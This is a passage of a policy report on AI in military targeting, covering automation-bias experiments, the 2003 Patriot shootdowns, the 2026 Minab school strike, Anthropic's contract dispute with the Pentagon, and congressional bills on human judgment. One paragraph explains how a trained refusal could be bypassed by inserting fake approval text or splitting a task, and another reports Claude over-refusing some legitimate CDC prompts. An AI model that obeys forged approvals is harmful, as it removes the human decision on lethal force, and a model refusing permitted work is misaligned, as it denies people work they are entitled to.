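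Staff need training in what the tool does not check. The inspector can ask both staff and the manufacturer which errors the tool would catch, then compare their answers. If staff expect a warning about old intelligence and the manufacturer never built one, the training has failed, however many courses they have attended. Exercises should also include cases where the software is wrong, so that staff practice disagreeing with it.

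*Authority to refuse.* An approver must be able to refuse or delay approval without risking their career. The inspector would ask for a list of refusals and find out what happened to the people who made them. If officers refused none of a thousand targets, they may be approving everything, or their staff may have already removed the bad ones. An exercise can distinguish the two if the organisers hide enough known mistakes among the targets. An officer who catches all 20 hidden mistakes could still be missing about one in seven overall. To be 95 percent confident that the officer misses fewer than one in twenty, the organisers would need to hide 59 mistakes and see the officer catch them all.

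The Cove would also require a second person's approval when the expected harm is high or a partner supplied the recommendation. The second approval helps only if that person does more than read the first person's conclusion on the same screen.

The record of each approval should let an investigator reconstruct what the approver saw, including the dates of the images, the score, the model version and any dismissed warnings. An entry that reads "approved, 14:16" shows who is responsible but not whether they had reason to approve. The record also has to reach people who are still choosing targets, so they can avoid repeating any mistake.

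### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice in favour of one's own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

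Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, ran one of the larger experiments on the subject. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered the survey's questions about AI correctly.

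*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports the results of a later run of the same experiment, with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. It compares the cadets with the 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to use the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shape of its wingtips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after they answered, an adviser recommended an answer, and they could then keep or change their own. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether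 its advice was right.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of the easier AI rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice that was wrong, after adjusting for age, skill and other differences | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

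The third row is more useful because it leaves out the rounds in which the AI was right. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets, do not overlap. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60 percent lower.

Part of the comparison is less flattering to the cadets than it looks. With two possible answers, 52 percent is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and still finds a difference, but this adjustment can't show how people who were guessing would have acted if they had known the task.

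The aversion figures in the last row are doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But they report 516 such rounds for the cadets, and 236 cadets would have received AI advice in only about 524 of the easier rounds in total. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer. If so, a cadet who kept that answer was counted as averse to algorithms.

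The cadets also changed their answers more often when they had heard that the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when they had heard that testing was still going on (4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But in the experiment, the description of the adviser had no connection with whether the advice was right, so a false claim of thorough testing would presumably have persuaded the cadets just as well. An inspector should therefore check whether what staff have heard about a tool's test results is true.

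The participants were students who completed a survey of about twelve minutes for a very small amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those contacted took part. The survey did not reproduce the exhaustion or pressure from commanders that military staff can face. The AI only named a side, so the results don't show how people respond to a language model that explains its recommendation in fluent prose. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, which may matter more in a targeting cell, where the danger is often that no warning appears.

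Accurate software can make the problem worse, because few people closely examine a suggestion after seeing hundreds of correct ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In the first weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries with operators at the controls shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both men aboard. On April 2, the Patriot system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles then hit the plane and killed its pilot.

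According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the Tornado appeared on the crew's screen as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and seemed to be coming straight at them. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

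The inquiry found the crew had followed their rules of engagement. The system's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. Their battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so they had no voice or data link to battalion headquarters and no wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

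Of the items on the inspector's list, the crew had the authority to hold fire and a little time. They lacked independent information, with little to go on beyond the screen and the unanswered query, and their training discouraged doubt. It is hard to blame them for not waiting, because if the missile had been real, they might have died waiting for a second opinion.

A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the department, found that Patriot had worked largely automatically in the war, which suits a heavy missile attack. But the batteries had faced only nine ballistic missiles, amid about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Even a low rate of false alarms is dangerous when almost everything in view is harmless, as with the intercepted messages in the triage example.

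### AI in the 2026 war with Iran

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Over the 38 days that Stanley described, the average was about 342 targets a day.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that AI systems help his staff process large amounts of information quickly while humans make the final decisions about what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* relays his account along with a March Washington Post report that went further, describing Maven as generating and prioritising targets. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told reporters that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to a few minutes. None of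 these accounts describes software approving a strike.

### What is known about the strike on the school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school on the first day of the war. The Los Angeles Times' September article says more than 150 people were killed, including at least 123 children. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults killed.

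Central Command received the investigators' report in April, but the Pentagon has not published it. Nearly everything known about its contents comes from anonymous officials.

| Claim | Basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The school had its own walls and entrances by about 2017 | Commercial satellite images | Anyone with the images can check it |
| US missiles hit the school | Early damage assessments, described by unnamed sources; UN investigators | Strong, though the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility |
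| The targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Unnamed officials, in reports by several news organizations | Strong, but unpublished |
| Commanders bypassed warnings that target information was out of date | CNN's unnamed sources | Alleged |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials involved in the investigation | Alleged; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
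| AI chose the school, or moved it up the list | No published evidence | Unknown |

Many newspapers have reported the claim about over-reliance on Maven, but the articles in the Los Angeles Times, The New Indian Express and Hindustan Times (*AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*) all rest on one investigation by Bloomberg News. Bloomberg interviewed more than two dozen people for it, but the articles still count as a single source, so the claim is less well supported than it looks.

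Many of the failures officials describe involved people and databases and came years before the war. In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to MIDB, the official targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Staff reviewed the same building several more times without updating the database. MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

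The site already had the wrong label when staff loaded it into Maven along with other potential targets. The school was then among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it was unclear why. A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

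If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not measure. Staff took the lack of a warning from the software to mean that somebody or something had checked. An inspector who had asked both the staff and the manufacturer what Maven would catch might have found the mismatch before the war.

CNN's sources describe a different failure. Cohen reports that military databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". Both accounts could be true, because analysts may have waited for an alert in Maven while commanders overrode warnings elsewhere. But the two failures call for different remedies, since better alerts would help analysts who never saw one and do little to stop commanders from ignoring them.

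There is reasonable evidence that AI was part of the process that led to the strike, but it is much less clear that AI caused it. A staff working with paper lists drawn from the same database would also have found the school labelled as a military site. They would have worked more slowly, and the delay might have given somebody a chance to look at a recent picture. The published accounts can't show whether anyone would have done so.

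The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists, who usually reviewed such targets although no rule required it, did not review this one. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and planners had decided not to involve it. The specialists might have questioned the site, since their work includes mapping where civilians are.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed war crimes in its strikes in Minab and the town of Lamerd. The mission judged that US forces had not taken every practicable step to confirm that they were attacking a military site. That finding isn't binding, and it doesn't depend on Maven's role, since the duty to verify falls on the attacker.

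The investigation has not helped the rest of the military much either. CNN's sources said that while US forces were still striking Iran, Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with those involved, so only a handful of officers could see them. Leaders had also not ordered the third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage.

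The Straits Times reported in October that senior officials intended to withhold the report on the Iran school strike until after the midterm elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). It had still not appeared by early December. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, but this deadline is weak because the 30 days do not start while officials maintain that the investigation is continuing.

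### How much attention each target could get

The strike rate gives a rough estimate of the time available per target. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the average is 1,440 times the number of approvers on duty, divided by the number of targets that day.

| Approvers on duty around the clock | 1,000 targets a day | 342 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 21 minutes |
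| 20 | 29 minutes | 84 minutes |

Nobody has published the number of people who approved strikes on Iran. The figure of 20 is the approximate size of the team that ran Maven targeting for the Army's 18th Airborne Corps before 2026, and those people were targeting staff, not approvers. If the 20 worked twelve-hour shifts, only ten would be on duty at once, which leaves about 14 minutes of one person's time per target on the first day. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each had to examine every target, each would have less than five minutes.

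These figures are averages, and for the first day they are slightly too high, because there were more than 1,000 targets and staff also spend time on targets they reject. But they could be far too low for deliberate targets, which staff can study for weeks before a war begins. Minab was probably a deliberate target, since the site had been in the database for years. If so, the approvers in principle had more than 1.4 minutes, but the order for an overwhelming first day took away much of that extra time by shortening the period for finalising targets.

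The calculation also doesn't measure how people used their time or how current their information was. A commander may approve a whole list without considering each target individually. An analyst who has half an hour and a seven-year-old photograph may be less likely to spot a school than one who has two minutes and a photograph from last week.

A similar figure from another war shows how unreliable such numbers can be. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each suggestion from a program called Lavender. The Israeli military called the magazine's figures "baseless in fact", according to The Cove. Kahn and colleagues think the 20-second claim was probably wrong, and that the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept better explains the program's use. An inspector should ask about that level as well as the time, because the level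 determines how many doubtful names reach the approver.

### People make these mistakes without AI

AI should be compared with a real human staff rather than an ideal one. In August 2021, US forces misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians with a drone strike. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some of the targeting data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts to update it by hand. A similar effort for several thousand targets in North Korea began in 2017 and took more than a year.

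In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. A rule that crews always favour their own judgment would not have saved the passengers.

Ramos, the Ranger officer whose platoon fired on the wrong location in 2009, concedes that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But all his inputs agreed, so software could have helped only if it had data that contradicted them, such as the exact positions of his own men. His case better supports having a person decide with the machine's help than leaving the machine out.

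The Minab strike also partly supports the case for more software. Walls, a football pitch and brightly painted play areas were visible from space years before the strike. A program that compared recent images with the database could have flagged the mismatch without relying on an analyst to stay alert and remember to file a note. Palantir has since added a check to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the check had already caught some anomalies, but didn't say how many, or how often it raised false alarms.

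A fair test could settle much of this. Testers would collect several hundred old targets whose true nature is now known, including some with out-of-date records. They would give the same set to staff working alone, to software alone, and to staff using the software, all under wartime time limits. They should count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately. They should also check whether, when the software fails to flag a mistake, staff using it are less likely to catch that mistake than staff working alone.

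Software that lowers the error rate can still lead to more mistaken attacks if it also lets staff approve targets faster. If staff working alone approve 100 targets and 4 percent are wrong, they attack four places by mistake. If software halves the error rate but lets them approve 300 targets in the same time, they attack six. Commanders might reply that a faster campaign saves lives overall by ending the war sooner. That could be true, but a test of accuracy can't establish it.

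The best evidence about Minab would be Maven's logs from February, showing what appeared on the screen beside the school and who looked at it. The Pentagon could also run Palantir's new check on the target list from just before the war. If the check flagged the school and thirty other sites, staff could have examined them all before the first missile was launched, but if it flagged nine hundred others, someone in a hurry would probably have approved them all without examining them.

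## What AI suppliers can require in their contracts

An AI supplier can try to require a human decision even where Directive 3000.09 does not. Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use its language model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by excluding the company from its systems. By December 2026, two federal courts had ruled differently on the exclusion.

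### What a supplier can enforce

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic's controls worked, based mostly on undisputed evidence.

A usage policy lists what customers may and may not do with a product. Anthropic's policy for the department allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not see how the military used the model. If a unit broke the rules on a classified network, the company would probably learn of it only from an insider, a contractor or a newspaper.

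The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the safeguard records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

A supplier can train a model to decline certain requests. The refusal is part of the model, so it still works on a network the supplier cannot reach. But it is a poor way to guarantee a human decision. A model trained to refuse to order an attack without a person's approval can check for that approval only in the text it receives. A program that adds "approved by the duty officer" to every request could therefore get past the refusal. A programmer could also ask the model only whether a picture shows a missile launcher, and have a second program fire if the answer is yes.

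Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

*Control of where the model runs.* A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. When Claude runs on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down after handing it over. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it. Anthropic's only remaining leverage is that it can withhold the next model or train it differently.

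A supplier could also agree to provide its model only for data centres, not for installation on drones. This would prevent a drone out of radio contact from using the model to pick targets, but a program in the data centre could still use the model to choose a target and send a drone to hit it.

### From "all lawful uses" to an ultimatum

For about two years, the department did not treat Anthropic's limits as an obstacle. It began using Claude in 2024, gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

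The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December 4 until March 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering.

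On January 9, 2026, Hegseth applied the demand to every supplier. In his AI strategy memo, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Because the law already bound the department, the clause's main effect is to remove the supplier's own limits. Whether a person must approve a strike then depends entirely on the law and the military's rules, including a directive that requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment".

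Amodei gave practical reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In a January 15 email, he told Michael that the proposals came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing the department's operations. But Anthropic also argued that giving up the limits would contradict the company's values and founding purpose. A more reliable model would answer the practical objection to autonomous weapons, but not necessarily the objection based on the company's values and purpose.

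The limit on weapons was also fairly narrow. It apparently let officers use Claude to summarise intelligence about possible targets, as long as a person decided on the attack. It would not have prevented a strike like the one on the school in Minab if people approved the target from an outdated record, as officials have described.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that the department had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

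If Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the California case, pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. On February 26 Amodei publicly refused, but he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

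### The measures of February and March

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the department. Hegseth then banned companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped a company that makes boots for the Army from using Claude to write its advertising.

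On March 3 Hegseth signed formal designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Michael had supplied the reasons in a four-page memo the day before. They fared unevenly in the California case:

| Michael's reason | What the California record showed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | It has no access to a model after delivery. The government later argued instead that a new version might contain hidden changes |
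| Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions | Michael said its leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call in real time for an exception to a limit |
| Anthropic questioned the use of Claude during active operations | An executive had made a comment to a software vendor. Amodei told the department before the designation that he had no objection to that use |
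| Anthropic had become hostile in the press | Amodei had criticised the department's position in public, which Lin held to be protected speech |

The second reason is the most serious, because a commander who needs an exception while missiles are in the air cannot wait to reach a company executive. But that reason concerned exceptions to only two limits, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

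A usage policy can be weak because a supplier has few ways to find out how the military uses its model. One way is to ask a vendor, but suppliers will be less likely to ask if officials treat the question as a sign of hostility.

On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but the two sides did not reach a deal.

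### Two laws and two results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the department had used two laws, which courts in different places review.

| | District court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
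| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the measures before it | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the department, 2–1 |

In April the appeals judges gave great weight to the war with Iran. They saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. They balanced this against having judges manage how the department obtains vital AI technology during a conflict.

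Lin's August judgment in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California covered the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the first law. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that the company did not meet that law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The department's own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. She did not order the department to buy Claude, and nobody disputed that it could choose another vendor.

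On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the blacklisting of Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as "manipulating" its design and operation. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

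In a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas reasoned for the majority that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. He also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views on AI policy.

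That reasoning could apply to many companies besides Anthropic. Any developer can train its model to refuse requests, so any developer that insists on a human decision might fit the description. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson similarly warned in her dissent that a contractor could now have to choose between agreeing to the secretary's demands and being designated a national security threat. But the law still requires the secretary to find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

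The two rulings only partly conflict. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law, which defines risk more narrowly, but the two courts drew different conclusions about free speech from much the same events. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the department. The appeals ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government, and Lin's judgment rejects the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

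On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18 and denied that the case raised legal questions of broad significance.

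The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the September ruling may not be final.

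### What other suppliers accepted

The January memo covers any contract for AI services, so it should also apply to OpenAI, Google and the other companies that signed agreements in May to put their models on classified networks. In February, while pressing Anthropic to sign, Hegseth told the company that its competitors had never raised the same concerns. His remark does not establish what those companies' contracts contain.

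OpenAI announced its deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a message to his staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". His judgment is weak evidence too, because he was a competitor who had just lost the department as a customer.

A better test of a supplier's terms is what would happen to them if the department rewrote Directive 3000.09. The clauses below are invented examples that show the differences.

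| Clause | What it adds to existing policy | If the department loosens the directive |
|---|---|---|
| The department may use the model for any lawful purpose | Nothing | The supplier has no say |
| The model will not direct weapons where law or department policy requires human control | A contractual promise to follow existing rules | The promise loosens too |
| The department will follow Directive 3000.09 as issued on January 25, 2023 | A contractual promise to follow that text | The supplier can still insist on the 2023 standard |
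| A person must approve every target before an attack | A new requirement | The requirement stays until both sides change the contract |

The second clause is the easiest to misread as a promise of human control. The directive does not require human control of every weapon, so if senior officials approved a loitering munition that selects its own targets, the clause would probably allow the model to run in it. Phrases such as "where required" and "consistent with policy", in OpenAI's terms or any other supplier's, make the terms depend on the policy, so a reader needs to check what the policy requires.

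The third clause is firmer because it cites a text from a specific date. A supplier could hold the department to the 2023 design and testing rules, but it would still have to argue about what level of human judgment was appropriate.

Even a promise that only repeats policy has some value. If the department broke the promise, the supplier might be able to end its contract or claim a breach, whereas members of the public generally cannot enforce the directive. But the supplier would first have to find out, and it may never do so if the AI is used on a classified network.

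### NSPM-11's order to end contracts

NSPM-11, which the president signed in June while both lawsuits were pending, orders the government to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy. It also allows waivers.

The word "repeated" suggests that one disagreement over a clause is not enough. A company would be at greater risk if it refused "any lawful use" in several negotiations or kept delivering models that declined military tasks. The memorandum's policy calls for AI that is steerable, controllable and reliable. An official could argue that a model trained to refuse an order is neither steerable nor controllable, and the supplier could answer that a model that attacks the wrong target is not reliable.

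Waivers matter because the government may still want what an unwelcome supplier sells. In April 2026, weeks after Hegseth had called Anthropic's stance incompatible with American principles, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, the company's new model. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency was starting to deploy it. A waiver would let an agency keep such a model, but a supplier that depends on a waiver is in a weak position to demand that a human decide on lethal force.

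Officials can put pressure on suppliers through the order to end contracts as well as through the supply-chain laws. If they act because of a company's public criticism, Lin's reasoning would give the company a defence. But neither court's ruling requires the department to keep buying from a company that refuses a contract term.

### Who should set the limit

Officials say the department now keeps a human in the loop, and Anthropic's limit on weapons required little more than that. The two sides disagree over whether a company may hold the department to this practice if the department later decides to change it.

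The department bases its case on accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a secretary of defense, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company for setting a bad rule. If five suppliers each wrote their own definition of an autonomous weapon, an officer using several models would also need to know which one might refuse a task, possibly with only seconds to act.

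Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

Anthropic's side can answer that a maker often knows best where its product fails. A company that builds a truck engine may refuse to certify it for aircraft, and this does not give the company command of the Air Force. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier, so the military did not have to keep using Anthropic's products. An "any lawful use" clause protects people only as far as the law does, and the law places no explicit limits on where in the kill chain the military may use AI.

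The department is right that it needs to know how a model will behave before relying on it in combat, and that it cannot stop to ask a supplier for permission. According to commentary in Lawfare soon after the February announcements, the concerns about Claude's reliability as a supply were real, but the government's measures had serious legal problems. Those concerns are a good reason to choose another vendor or to test for refusals before buying, but not to make a contractor with no military use for Claude give it up.

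Anthropic has a strong case for declining to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe. But a supplier's refusal is a weak way to ensure that humans decide when to use lethal force, because it covers only that supplier's model. The department can still build the same autonomous weapon with a model from a company that accepts "any lawful use".

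## Proposals to write the human decision into law or treaty

An act of Congress would cover every model the Department of Defense uses, whichever company supplied it. The department also could not rewrite or waive the statute unless Congress had given it that power, whereas the secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09 and the deputy secretary can waive its senior review.

Congress usually makes military law through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) call it one of the few bills that must pass every year. They cite the 2019 act, which effectively banned the government from using the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. That ban is easy to apply because it names the companies. A rule about human judgment is harder to write, and Congress can make it as vague as the department's directive.

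### What the Senate committee approved

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the act for fiscal year 2027 on June 10, 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, but it also sets rules for the human role. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) explains that most of these rules are in section 1647, which covers both autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting.

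| Senate provision | Compared with the 2023 directive | Effect on decision-support tools |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Adds a duty, because the directive only requires designs that allow it | Applies when a person decides to use force, not when software ranks targets |
| Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" | New term, with a definition | Covers tools, but much of the definition fits only weapons |
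| Means of intervention, termination and manual control | Broader than the directive's rules for operator-supervised weapons | Little, because a tool uses no force that anyone could stop |
| Records of target-selection data and logic | Largely new | Potentially large |
| Reviews before development and before fielding | Mostly repeats the directive, but adds two risk tiers | The department must also sort military AI into the tiers |
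| Incident repository | New | Covers failures of military AI as well as weapons |
| Training to question, override or disengage AI outputs | Extends the directive's training rules | Direct |

The small change of wording in the first row would require the department to make sure that people actually exercised judgment. "Appropriate" would stay flexible, but the two tiers would limit that flexibility. The department would have to assign each system to a tier by its risk to military personnel and civilians, and each tier would require a set level of human judgment. An inspector could then check whether a unit had met the level required for its system.

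For software that only suggests targets, the records may matter most. If Maven had to keep the data and logic behind each selection, an investigator could see that the "four sources" pointing to the shopkeeper Karim all came from one phone. But the records would help only after a strike, unless officers saw them before approving it. Just Security concludes that the Senate proposals focus on the final decision to use force and do not fully address AI's earlier role, such as nominating targets or analysing people's daily movements.

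The committee also wrote some outright bans. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes one, which prohibits lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" and has no waiver. However, Basumallik and colleagues point out that the text does not directly address the directive's own waiver process, so it is unclear whether a deputy secretary could still skip the senior review in an emergency.

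Congress would rely on the office of the director of operational test and evaluation to ensure that the systems work in realistic conditions. This would add to the office's work, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

Besides Section 1647, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has a section on oversight of the rules of engagement. That section may also matter, because a firm requirement for human approval is most likely to already exist in those rules.

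### The two bills behind the committee's text

The committee's language largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and borrows heavily from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. All four are Democrats, but the committee's Republican majority accepted the language.

As introduced, Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), defines "ultimate human responsibility" as "the ability of a human commander or operator to exercise informed human agency". The person must be able to understand the weapon's operational context, to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", and to ensure that it complies with the law. The bill would require the secretary to ensure that any autonomous weapon "or artificial intelligence capability" makes this possible.

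That seems to require at least a human on the loop, but the bill's design duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". The duties on supervision, intervention and manual control also apply only "when appropriate given system design". If an engineer leaves the radio out of a loitering munition to save weight, nobody can call it back, and the manufacturer can argue that intervention is not appropriate given that design. The duty would then depend on the design choice it was meant to govern. Whether a final act includes the qualifier about system design could matter more than whether it includes Kelly's phrase.

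Other parts of Kelly's bill are firmer. The department could not field a weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision until the director of operational test and evaluation certified it. Independent testers would first try to jam, spoof and manipulate the weapon, and would have to test it again after any significant software update. The director would publish testing standards within 18 months.

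The bill would require staff to report cases in which AI "selected or engaged targets" against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". An officer who rejected Karim as a target would probably have to report the error, which would give somebody a reason to correct Karim's record before he appeared on the next list. The wording also treats AI as able to select targets, but the department denies that its agent network does so.

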